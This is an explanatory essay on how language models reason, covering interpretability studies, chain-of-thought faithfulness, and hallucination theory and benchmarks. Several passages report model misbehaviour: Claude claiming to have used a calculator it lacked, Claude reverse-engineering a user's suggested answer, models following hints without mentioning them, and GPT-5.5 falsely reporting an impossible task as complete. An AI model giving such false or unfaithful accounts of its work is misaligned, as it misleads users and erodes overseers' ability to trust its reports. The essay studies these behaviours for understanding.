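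Kambhampati's hypothesis would be easier to test if it specified how far retrieval can reach beyond existing text. Gowers suggests a measure that might help, the length of the shortest set of hints an expert would need to reconstruct a proof. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, and the second to generalise Erdős's construction. A third, suggested by Sawin, would be to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping certain primes small. Gowers, who admits he is "speculating wildly", guesses that the full list would be fairly short, and shorter than the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof for a related Erdős problem.

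On this measure the model went somewhat beyond the literature, but not very far. Later results went further. In *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026), a mathematician who had planned to reach an exponent of 4/5 credits GPT-5.6 Pro with the "decisive new idea" that led to the best possible value, 2/3. The model started from a human plan that didn't include this improvement. Gowers expected AI to produce solutions that would be harder to dismiss as easy in hindsight. By November AI systems had proved VP ≠ VNP. They had also proved the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician's guidance, and the community behind the proof checker Lean certified that proof as correct. These proofs can still be described as approximate retrieval, but only if "approximate" is defined very broadly.

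### How one system can do both

Part of the contrast comes from comparing different systems. Apple tested models from early 2025, while OpenAI used an unreleased model more than a year later. Nobody has published results for that model on the Tower of Hanoi, but if Bubeck is right, the model might solve the puzzles easily.

A single system could plausibly fail at a long puzzle and still solve an open mathematical problem. One illegal move makes a 1,023-move puzzle solution worthless, but someone looking for a proof can try a hundred bad ideas and drop them, as long as the final argument holds. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt, it has about a 63% chance of finding at least one in a hundred attempts. This only helps if someone can recognise the correct proof among the failures, which experts or a proof checker can do in mathematics.

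The tasks also require different abilities. Solving a long Tower of Hanoi puzzle means applying a well-known method hundreds of times without a mistake. The unit distance problem required finding the right idea, and a wide knowledge of mathematics helps far more with that than with moving disks. So a mathematician can lose count halfway through a long puzzle and still be able to prove theorems.

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, discusses Apple's paper in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM. He concedes that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. But he replies that people invented computers and calculators to do long, tedious calculations reliably, so we should expect an advanced AI to combine human adaptability with a machine's reliability. This is reasonable to expect of a product, and a model can meet the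 demand for the Tower of Hanoi by writing and running a short program. It is less convincing as a test of reasoning, because a pocket calculator would meet the reliability requirement and most people would not.

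## What happens inside the model, and whether its written reasoning shows it

Good output, such as a correct proof, doesn't establish what kind of process produced it, as Block's machine illustrates. Researchers can study the process directly by examining the numbers inside a network while it computes an answer. They can also test how closely the chain of thought, which reads like a record of the process, relates to it.

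### Reading and altering a network

Each unit in a network passes a value, called an activation, to the next layer. The weights stay the same after training, but the activations change with every text. Anyone with a copy of the model can record them, but working out what they mean is harder.

One method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact about the text from the activations alone, such as whether the subject of "The keys to the cabinet" is singular or plural. If a probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain this information, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner explain that researchers also have to change the activations and see whether the output changes to match. In one study they cite, erasing the information about singular and plural made a model worse at choosing verbs that agreed with their subjects, so the model must have relied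 on it.

Researchers can also copy activations from one run into another, as Studdiford and Lupyan did with attention heads.

### General procedures and shortcuts in small networks

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million weights on short programs. Each program had sixteen lines that set a letter equal to a digit or to another letter, then a last line naming the letter whose value the model had to give. If the program contained "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j", and the last line named w, the correct answer was 2. The chain leading to the answer could be up to four steps long, and the remaining lines formed chains that didn't affect it.

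At first the network learned only that the answer was a digit, and it got about 12% right. It then began to answer with the digit from the program's first or second line, which raised its accuracy to 56% because the answers to longer chains tended to be on those lines. Much later its accuracy jumped again, and it ended above 99.9% on programs it hadn't seen.

To find out how it did this, the researchers changed the digit at the start of a chain, for example from "k = 2" to "k = 7". They then copied activations from the network's run on the altered program into its run on the original, one place at a time. If this made the network answer 7, that place was on the digit's route. A few specialised attention heads carried the digit along the chain from line to line. The mechanism depended on how the lines were connected, not on which letters and digits they contained, and Millière and Buckner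 count it as a clear case of a general procedure.

The network still used its shortcut. When a chain of two or three steps began on the first line, the network took the digit from that line, and the general procedure overrode the shortcut only when necessary. A right answer could come from either process, so the 99.9% score doesn't show which one produced it. The network had learned only from 450,000 programs of a single kind, not from ordinary language. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn a general procedure from examples, but not that any chatbot has.

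Another network learned the board game Othello from only lists of moves. Millière and Buckner report that researchers could use probes to read the position on the board from the network's activations. When researchers altered the activations for one square, as if the disc on it had been flipped, the network's next move changed to one that was legal on the altered board. The network had evidently learned to keep track of the board. Later studies suggest that it does this by combining many local rules, which sometimes conflict, rather than by using a single consistent algorithm. The combined result is usually right, but it could be wrong in an unusual position that a proper algorithm would handle.

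*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) studied models that had learned from ordinary text. It describes a circuit, meaning a part of a network responsible for a particular behaviour, that completes syllogisms such as "All A are B; all B are C; so all A are". The circuit suppresses B, which appears twice, and passes the relevant term, C, on to the end. It was necessary and sufficient for syllogisms written in symbols, and it worked across several forms of syllogism and in models of different designs and sizes.

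With ordinary words, the models' knowledge of the world interfered. For example, the premises "all penguins are birds" and "all birds can fly" imply that all penguins can fly, but that conclusion conflicts with nearly everything a model has read about penguins. According to Millière and Buckner, such conflicting knowledge can override the circuit.

The riddle experiments couldn't show whether a model had a general procedure that something else had blocked. In this case, researchers found both the procedure and what interferes with it, so a wrong answer about penguins doesn't prove that a model can't do syllogisms. But a model that can apply the exception for lodgers may still give the tenant the usual rule.

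### Inside a commercial model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a substitute network with 30 million units called features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. They traced how the features affected one another on a given prompt, then tested the result by strengthening or suppressing the same features in the original model.

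Claude completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". The researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". These results suggest that Claude was not just recalling a similar sentence it had memorised.

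Claude therefore used an intermediate step that appeared nowhere in the text. It also used a direct link from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route. It is less clear whether the two-step route is a general procedure. The second step can take different states as input, so it is more flexible than a memorised sentence. But the link from Texas to Austin does not help Claude find the capital of California, so in that respect each link is specific to its content.

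Claude also used a mixture of methods for addition. For 36 + 59, one path estimated that the sum was about 92, while another calculated from 6 + 9 that the last digit must be 5. Together they gave 95. The last-digit path relied on a memorised table of single-digit sums, as people do, but Claude also used that table outside arithmetic exercises. In a list of academic references, the table helped predict the year volume 36 of a journal appeared, by adding 36 to 1959. Replacing the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

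The study also found that Claude sometimes plans ahead, which bears on the argument that a model only predicts the next word. The researchers gave Claude the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", and had it write the second. Features for "rabbit" were active before Claude began the second line, which then led up to that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the line ended in "habit" instead. They found planned rhymes in about half the poems they examined.

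In a medical example, Claude had to choose one more question to ask about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and pain in her upper abdomen. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active although the prompt didn't mention it, and Claude suggested asking about disturbed vision. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude asked about appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem. In a case of suspected heart failure, the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude was comparing diagnoses.

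Lindsey and colleagues selected these cases because the method worked on them. It gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those explanations captured only part of the computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that it took a few hours of human effort to understand what the model did with a prompt of a few dozen words. The cases show that such mechanisms exist in a commercial model, but not how common they are. Outsiders can't repeat the work on the leading models of 2026 because their inner workings are trade secrets, as Quanta Magazine points out.

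### Explanations that leave out the cause

After Claude answered "95", the researchers asked how it got there. Claude said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but the traced computation showed a different method. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but had to learn its own way of doing it.

That explanation came after the answer, so it couldn't have influenced it. A chain of thought comes before the answer and might. Faithfulness is the degree to which it shows what actually produced the answer, and Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples:

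- Claude had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a problem. It wrote that it was taking the square root of 64, and the features confirmed this.
- It had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't work out directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the researchers found no sign of any calculation.
- It got the same cosine problem, but the user mentioned having worked out the final answer by hand as 4. Claude knew that it would have to multiply the cosine by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine.

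When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Claude's chain of thought on the cosine problem ended at the new number. On the square root problem, Claude reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

Other researchers have tested faithfulness without looking inside the model. They add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B, and see whether the model switches to B. If it does, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. Anthropic researchers ran such a test on reasoning models in 2025. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites it among studies that found that models often follow a hint without mentioning it.

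How often a model mentions a hint depends on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. It also cites a comparison in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other models, though the comparison covered only three reasoning models and one type of hint. A high score on one test therefore doesn't show that a model is generally honest about its sources.

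The tenant can easily supply a hint herself. If she writes that she is sure the landlord must return the deposit, the chatbot may agree because she said so but give an argument that refers only to the law.

### Training on irrelevant steps

Hint tests show that a chain of thought can omit something important, but not whether the steps it does contain help produce the answer. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this with mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. A*, a standard search algorithm, solved each maze and left a trace, a list of the cells it had considered and their distances. The researchers trained transformers with about 380 million weights on 500,000 mazes, with or without these traces.

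In one version of the training set, the researchers paired each maze with its correct path but a trace from a different maze. They tested each network on 1,000 new mazes. A path counted as correct if it reached the goal without going through a wall. A trace counted as valid only if every step was a legitimate move of the algorithm and the trace led to the path the network gave.

| What the training examples contained | Correct paths | Correct paths with a valid trace |
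|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | No trace |
| Correct trace and path | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Trace from another maze, and correct path | 83.3% | 0% |

The irrelevant traces helped as much as the correct ones. On mazes that resembled caves, networks trained on similar mazes with swapped traces found 89.1% of paths, compared with 56.2% for those trained with correct traces. Mixing the two kinds of trace in training worked worse than using either alone, so the researchers suggest that the traces' consistency matters more than their meaning.

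Written reasoning may help because the extra tokens give a network more room to compute, regardless of their content. Quanta Magazine mentions a 2024 study in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. But filler didn't help when He and colleagues trained small transformers to follow a series of rotations, and the models' accuracy fell to the level of guessing. The difference may be that the rotation task requires the network to carry an intermediate result forward in the text.

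The network trained on correct traces wrote traces that were connected to its answers. On familiar mazes, nearly all its correct paths came with a fully valid trace. The connection was weaker on harder problems. In a separate experiment with a smaller training set, the share of correct paths with valid traces fell from 87.9% on mazes of familiar difficulty to 51.8% on the hardest ones.

Valmeekam and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning, rewarding correct paths regardless of the traces. On the cave-like mazes, the accuracy of the network that had learned from correct traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its traces that were valid fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On the ordinary mazes, validity rose slightly. So training a model to get answers right doesn't reliably make its written steps right, and can make them worse. Commercial reasoning models also get much of their training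 from rewards for correct answers, but they start from vast amounts of human writing, in which steps are usually connected to conclusions. Results from small networks trained only on mazes are therefore weak evidence of how much that connection has weakened in commercial models.

### How many steps make a difference

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested existing reasoning models on ordinary maths problems. They made small random changes to the numbers in one step of a chain of thought, cut the chain off after that step, and had the model answer immediately. They measured how much this changed the probability of the model's original answer, compared with leaving the step alone. They did this once with the earlier steps intact (N) and once with the numbers in the earlier steps altered as well (S). A step's score is the average size of the two effects:

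score = ½ (|N| + |S|)

N is large if the model needs the step even when everything before it is intact. S is large if the step can lead the model to its answer without reliable support from earlier steps. The researchers call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning that altering the step changed the probability by at most half a percentage point on average.

On a standard set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. The decorative steps included some in which a model appeared to check its own work. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps preserved most of its accuracy, but deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Zhao and colleagues also trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 shortened chains of thought. Its chains on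 new problems shrank from 732 tokens to 488, and it still got 88% of the problems right.

Researchers could also make a model use a reasoning step it had ignored. By adding a fixed pattern to the activations for that step, they got models to follow a self-check and correct an earlier mistake. Whether a model uses what it has written therefore depends partly on its activations, so a reader can't tell from the words alone.

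Du and colleagues left the chain of thought unedited. They had a model continue from each point in it 50 times to estimate the probability of reaching the same final answer. They called a step consequential if it changed that probability by more than 10 percentage points. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and the probability didn't change. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

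Only about 2% of steps were consequential in a small Qwen model with extended thinking off, and the share was even lower with it on. The model may still need the other 98%. If it would work out the same subtotal every time it continued from a given point, writing the subtotal down doesn't change the probability, even if the answer depends on it. Du and colleagues make this point themselves, which is a reason not to treat their 2% and Zhao and colleagues' 30% to 60% as measurements of the same thing.

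They also tested whether a reader could pick out the consequential steps. Language models acting as judges did poorly, and the best scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the measurement noise. Models trained for the task did better on chains that ended in a wrong answer. Among the 0.5% of steps they rated most important, 55% to 60% were consequential when the final answer was wrong, but only 8% to 16% were when it was right. People might do better, but the study didn't test them.

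Du and colleagues then repeated the hint test with 100 stories whose narrators had behaved badly, according to most people who judged them. The model sided with the narrator in 37% of cases without a hint, and in 95% when the prompt suggested that the narrator wasn't in the wrong. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. In most cases the hint had apparently determined the answer before the model wrote anything, and even a chain of thought that mentioned the hint may not have contributed to the answer. The experiment used one model with 1.7 billion weights, so the percentages may not hold for larger models.

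### Whether to call it thinking

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue from results like these, in *Position*, that researchers should stop describing the text as reasoning or thinking and use the neutral term "intermediate tokens" instead. Their objection is that there is little evidence the text leads to the answer in any way a reader could follow logically, not that it fails to resemble human reasoning. They also say that treating it as an explanation gives users false confidence.

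One target of Kambhampati and colleagues is the "aha moment" that DeepSeek's researchers celebrated in an earlier reasoning model. A person who says "aha" has just realised something, but Kambhampati's group argues that a model has no such change of inner state, because the only difference when it computes the next token is that "aha" is now in the input.

This is right about the mechanism, but a small change to the input can have a large effect. Du and colleagues found that, in correct answers, steps expressing uncertainty were among those that most often mattered. Zhao and colleagues found self-checks that had no effect on the model's answer. Some aha moments affect the answer and others don't, so it would be a mistake to trust them on sight or to dismiss them all.

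A better argument is that a chain of thought can help a model without making sense to anyone. DeepSeek first trained a version whose chains mixed English and Chinese. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, further training to make the chains readable lowered its accuracy. They suggest thinking of the chain as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely. Future models might do better with intermediate steps that aren't words.

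Bubeck supported his remark about human-like reasoning by telling Quanta Magazine that anyone could look at the chain of thought behind the unit distance proof. But OpenAI had released only a summary, which two human experts rewrote with the help of another OpenAI model, and this can't settle whether the original chain was faithful. Mathematicians could still check the proof without knowing anything about the chain.

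### When the written steps have to matter

The best case for reading chains of thought comes from problems that a model can't solve without them. If a single pass can't follow the five cups through a long list of swaps, the model has to write down the intermediate positions and use them, so altering the text would change the answer. Du and colleagues cite two 2025 studies that found that chains of thought tend to be faithful when the model needs them to perform well. Their own results fit this, since nearly every response to the hardest competition problems had at least one consequential step, while responses to easier problems more often had none.

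Even then, the necessary information doesn't have to be in a form a reader would recognise. William Merrill, who helped prove what transformers can do with a chain of thought, told Quanta Magazine that there is "no guarantee" that it has to be meaningful. Training on human writing teaches models to use words in their usual sense, but later training that rewards only correct answers doesn't reward them for continuing to do so.

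The tenant's question is a less favourable case because it takes so few steps that a model may not need to write any of them down. The text could easily be an argument for an answer the model would have given anyway. The argument's clarity and organisation are weak evidence that the model reached its answer that way.

A model's written argument can be good even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. Claude said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, which isn't how it computed the sum, but carrying the 1 does show that the answer is 95. We can also find mistakes without seeing inside the model. Claude claimed that the cosine of 23,423 is 0.8, but a calculator gives about 0.755 in radians and 0.921 in degrees.

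Suppose the chatbot tells the tenant that her landlord had 30 days to return the deposit, that her tenancy ended on 1 June, and that the deadline was therefore 1 July. She can look up the period in the statute, find the date in her contract and count the days. If the chatbot says only that it has weighed all the relevant circumstances, she has nothing to look up, and the statement may not describe anything the model did.

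## Why models state falsehoods, and how often

The chatbot's reply to the tenant could go wrong in at least four ways:

- A false fact: it cites a court decision that doesn't exist.
- An unsupported claim: she pastes in her contract, and the reply describes a clause that isn't in it.
- An invalid inference: it has the right rule and the right dates, but the deadline it gives doesn't follow from them.
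- A false report of work: it says the chatbot checked the statute online, but the software never ran a search.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues include miscalculations, such as miscounting the letters in a word. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) excludes reasoning errors and counts only statements that neither the model's training nor the supplied documents support. *Innovation* (2026) describes an earlier theory in which a fact is whatever the source documents contain. Under that theory, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it is true. Hallucination rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies counted the same thing.

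Better reasoning would prevent invalid inferences almost by definition. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out in its chain of thought and counted one D. A model receives the word as a few tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", so spelling it out gives the model the individual letters to count.

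Reasoning can't supply a missing fact, such as a stranger's birthday. It might still help a model detect that it has no basis for an answer, or that a court decision it is about to cite is older than the statute the decision supposedly interprets. Unsupported claims about a contract should be easier to avoid when the whole contract is in the model's input, because the model could compare each claim with the text.

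Models' false reports about their own work are the hardest falsehoods to blame on poor reasoning. An agent's input normally includes a record of what its tools did, so an accurate report takes little thought. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. The model said it had completed the task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 had the top score on a leading test of abstract reasoning at the time, so weaker reasoning is unlikely to explain the increase. Training may have rewarded reports of success, but this test can't show whether it did.

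### Errors from error-free text

Models copy some of their false statements from their training text. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model would make errors even if all its training text were true. Their proof links writing true statements to the seemingly easier task of telling true statements from false ones.

Take all the plausible statements of some kind, such as claims about people's birthdays, and divide them into a set V of valid statements and a set E of errors. Then build a test in which half the statements are valid ones, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. A base model can take this test because it assigns a probability to every statement. Count a statement as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The proof shows that:

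rate of errors in the model's writing ≥ 2 × (rate of errors on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last two terms are usually small. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is close to zero even if "I don't know" also counts as valid. The term δ measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and the total the training text gives them.

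The model can fail the test by accepting a false statement or by rejecting a true one. If it accepts a false statement, that statement has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model will sometimes write it. If it rejects true statements, the rejected group still has about the same total probability as in the training text, because δ is small. Each true statement in that group has a probability of at most 1/|E|, which is very small, so most of the group's probability falls on false statements.

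A model that gets 20% of the test wrong will therefore write errors at least 40% of the time, minus the small corrections. If it can't tell right birthdays from wrong ones at all, it gets about half the test wrong, and nearly everything it writes about birthdays will be false.

The proof applies to any system fitted closely enough to the distribution of text, whether or not it is a transformer or predicts the next token, so it doesn't support the argument that models hallucinate because they only predict the next word. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if the model gives the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

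The paper says hallucination is avoidable, though people sometimes cite it as proof that it's inevitable. A program that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database, did sums with a calculator and answered "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. The theorem only implies that such a program can't also be a well-calibrated model of ordinary text, which a chatbot doesn't need to be.

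### Facts that appear only once

Models can tell true statements from false ones more reliably when they follow a pattern, which is why models rarely make spelling or grammar mistakes. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has to have seen each one in training. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate should be at least about as high as the share of training examples whose fact appears nowhere else in the data. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

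Facts that a model has seen only once can help us estimate its errors. This follows from a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%. Similarly, if many birthdays appear only once in the training text, the text probably leaves out many more, and people will ask about some of those.

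The exact lower limit on the error rate, which holds with 99% probability, is:

singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The singleton rate is the share of one-off facts, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. At a singleton rate of 20%, the limit for birthdays is about 18% with 100 million examples and about 8% with one million, less δ in each case. The limit is therefore close to the singleton rate only when the number of training examples is very large.

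This fits what a tenant might see. Thousands of web pages explain the rules on deposits, but a minor court's decision in a dispute like hers may appear on one page or none. A base model will probably get the rule right and the name of the case wrong. The wrong name will look right because case names follow a pattern. In a 2026 version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai and colleagues similarly say that one-off details lead to unavoidable errors, while recurring regularities such as grammar don't.

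Besides one-off facts, errors also arise when a model is badly suited to a task. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the two before it, so after "She lost it and was completely out of" they had no way to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". Unfamiliar questions cause errors too. Kalai and colleagues suggest that some models may go wrong when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, and the altered riddles at Princeton led models to make much the same kind of mistake.

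### Tests that reward guessing

Base models hallucinate, but post-training could teach them to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that developers undermine this by how they score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. One declines to answer the remaining 40 and scores 60. The other guesses on all 40, gets four right by luck and scores 64, so it ranks higher despite making 36 false statements. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the paper examined gave no credit for declining to answer, and the tenth gave partial credit.

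The proposed remedy is to charge for wrong answers and to state the price in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so a model gains by answering when its confidence is above the threshold and loses when its confidence is below. The sums for a model that is 80% confident are as follows.

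| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | Decline |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.) Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used penalties like these for years. Stating the threshold matters because the right level of caution is otherwise unclear, and two developers could each choose a sensible level and get very different scores.

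The argument about guessing is sound for tests that give no credit for declining to answer, because declining is then never the best strategy, however unsure the model is. It is harder to say how much of the hallucination in real products comes from this scoring. In a summary on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Evaluations affect models only through developers, who choose training methods partly by the resulting scores. The 2025 paper doesn't report an experiment in which a developer changed the scoring and the model then hallucinated less, though that would be the obvious test of the explanation.

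### When a name looks familiar

A study of the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests how one kind of false answer arises. Lindsey and colleagues found features that were active by default and made the model decline to answer. When a question mentioned someone well known, features that respond to familiar names suppressed these default features. Claude therefore answered a question about which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined when the researchers asked about Michael Batkin, a name they had made up. When they artificially activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, Claude said that he played chess.

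The same thing can happen without any interference. If the model has seen a name often enough to treat it as familiar but has learned little else about the person, its default of declining to answer switches off and it answers without reliable information. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write.

Another experiment found behaviour that fits this mechanism. Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about artworks and research papers, using the same templates for real but obscure items and for items they had invented. The models tended to decline questions about the invented items and guess at answers about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that an obscure item usually leaves some trace in the training text, so a guess has some chance of being right. They didn't look inside the models,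 so the cause could differ from the one in Claude.

These results suggest that asking a chatbot about something that doesn't exist, as people often do, is a poor test of whether it makes things up. A chatbot that declines to discuss an imaginary court decision may still invent details of a real one that few people have written about.

### What a hallucination rate measures

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test designed partly in response to the argument about guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 difficult questions with short, exact answers, on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models have no search or other tools. The instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, and say that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. The hallucination rate is then:

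wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

This formula measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. It leaves out right answers, so it differs from how often the model's answers are wrong, though the two are easy to confuse. Two imaginary models show the difference over 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Share of its answers that are wrong |
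|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold model | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30/40 = 75% | 30/90 = 33% |
| Cautious model | 40 | 6 | 54 | 6/60 = 10% | 6/46 = 13% |

Two in three of the bold model's answers are true, though a reader could take its hallucination rate of 75% to mean that three in four are false. The cautious model's answers are safer to rely on, but it leaves more than half the questions unanswered, perhaps including some it could have got right.

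A model can have a low hallucination rate even when most of its answers are wrong. In results published by Jackson and colleagues in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, compared with 81% for GPT-5. But Haiku got only 16% of the questions right, while GPT-5 got 39%. Leaving aside partly right answers, these figures imply that 58% of the answers Haiku gave were wrong, as were 56% of GPT-5's. Haiku was better at declining to answer, but the answers it did give were no more likely to be right.

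The firm replaced the questions in October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says the new set has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, so the scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and Claude Fable 5.1 with the highest accuracy, at 68%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had the highest Net Score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

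Fable's Net Score was 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Carbon's Net Score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% are enough to calculate its percentages of right and wrong answers, because only one combination gives both figures.

| | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 24% |
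| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 7% |

These are estimates from rounded figures, and the last column again leaves out partly right answers. Fable got more questions right, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Argon's Net Score wasn't in the top three, so it can't have got more than about 48% right. Part of its low rate therefore comes from answering fewer questions.

The hallucination rate of Google's models has fallen a great deal in a year. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on the original questions, the same as its two predecessors. The newer questions are harder, so an easier test doesn't explain the fall.

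A model can also get a very low rate by answering almost nothing. On the original version, Artificial Analysis at one point listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that can't have known much. The Net Score doesn't fully solve this. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth out of the 36 models they first tested.

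The firm's overall index now gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. A model that knew 60 answers in 100 and declined the rest would score 11 of the 15 available points. If it guessed the other 40 and got four right, it would score 6.4. Guessing on everything no longer raises a model's score on this leaderboard, although nobody has shown that the change in scoring caused the models to improve.

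A model's hallucination rate depends on the questions it is asked. Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own life and found no hallucinations from several of them. One of these, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a rate of 88% on AA-Omniscience. His test covered one person's biography, while Artificial Analysis had filtered the AA-Omniscience questions to be hard for leading models. Fan and colleagues mention a rate of about 1% for GPT-5 models writing about well-documented topics without web access, but GPT-5's rate on their own questions was 72%.

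### Answers that cite their sources

Fan and colleagues ran a test that comes closer to the tenant's situation than a quiz does. They wrote or collected 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. One model answered each question, and a second model, playing the user, asked two follow-up questions. Every request told the first model to cite sources for its factual claims. A third model then looked up the cited sources, read them in full where it could, and judged whether they existed and supported the claims. For programming, it looked for invented packages and functions instead.

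| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 with thinking | GPT-5.2 with thinking and web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The programming row gives the share of replies with at least one invention, while the three rows above it give the share of claims that were invented, so the average mixes two measures. Search greatly lowered the rate in research and medicine, but GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions rose slightly with search.

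Most of the remaining failures misrepresented real sources. On research questions, with search turned on, about 7% of Claude's claims cited a source that was wrong or couldn't be found, but 29.5% weren't supported by the source they cited. For GPT-5.2, the figures were about 6% and 51.6%. In one case, a model wrote that a test called SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge, but its designers wanted questions whose answers don't change over time. The reference was correct, so a reader who checked only that the paper existed would have missed the error.

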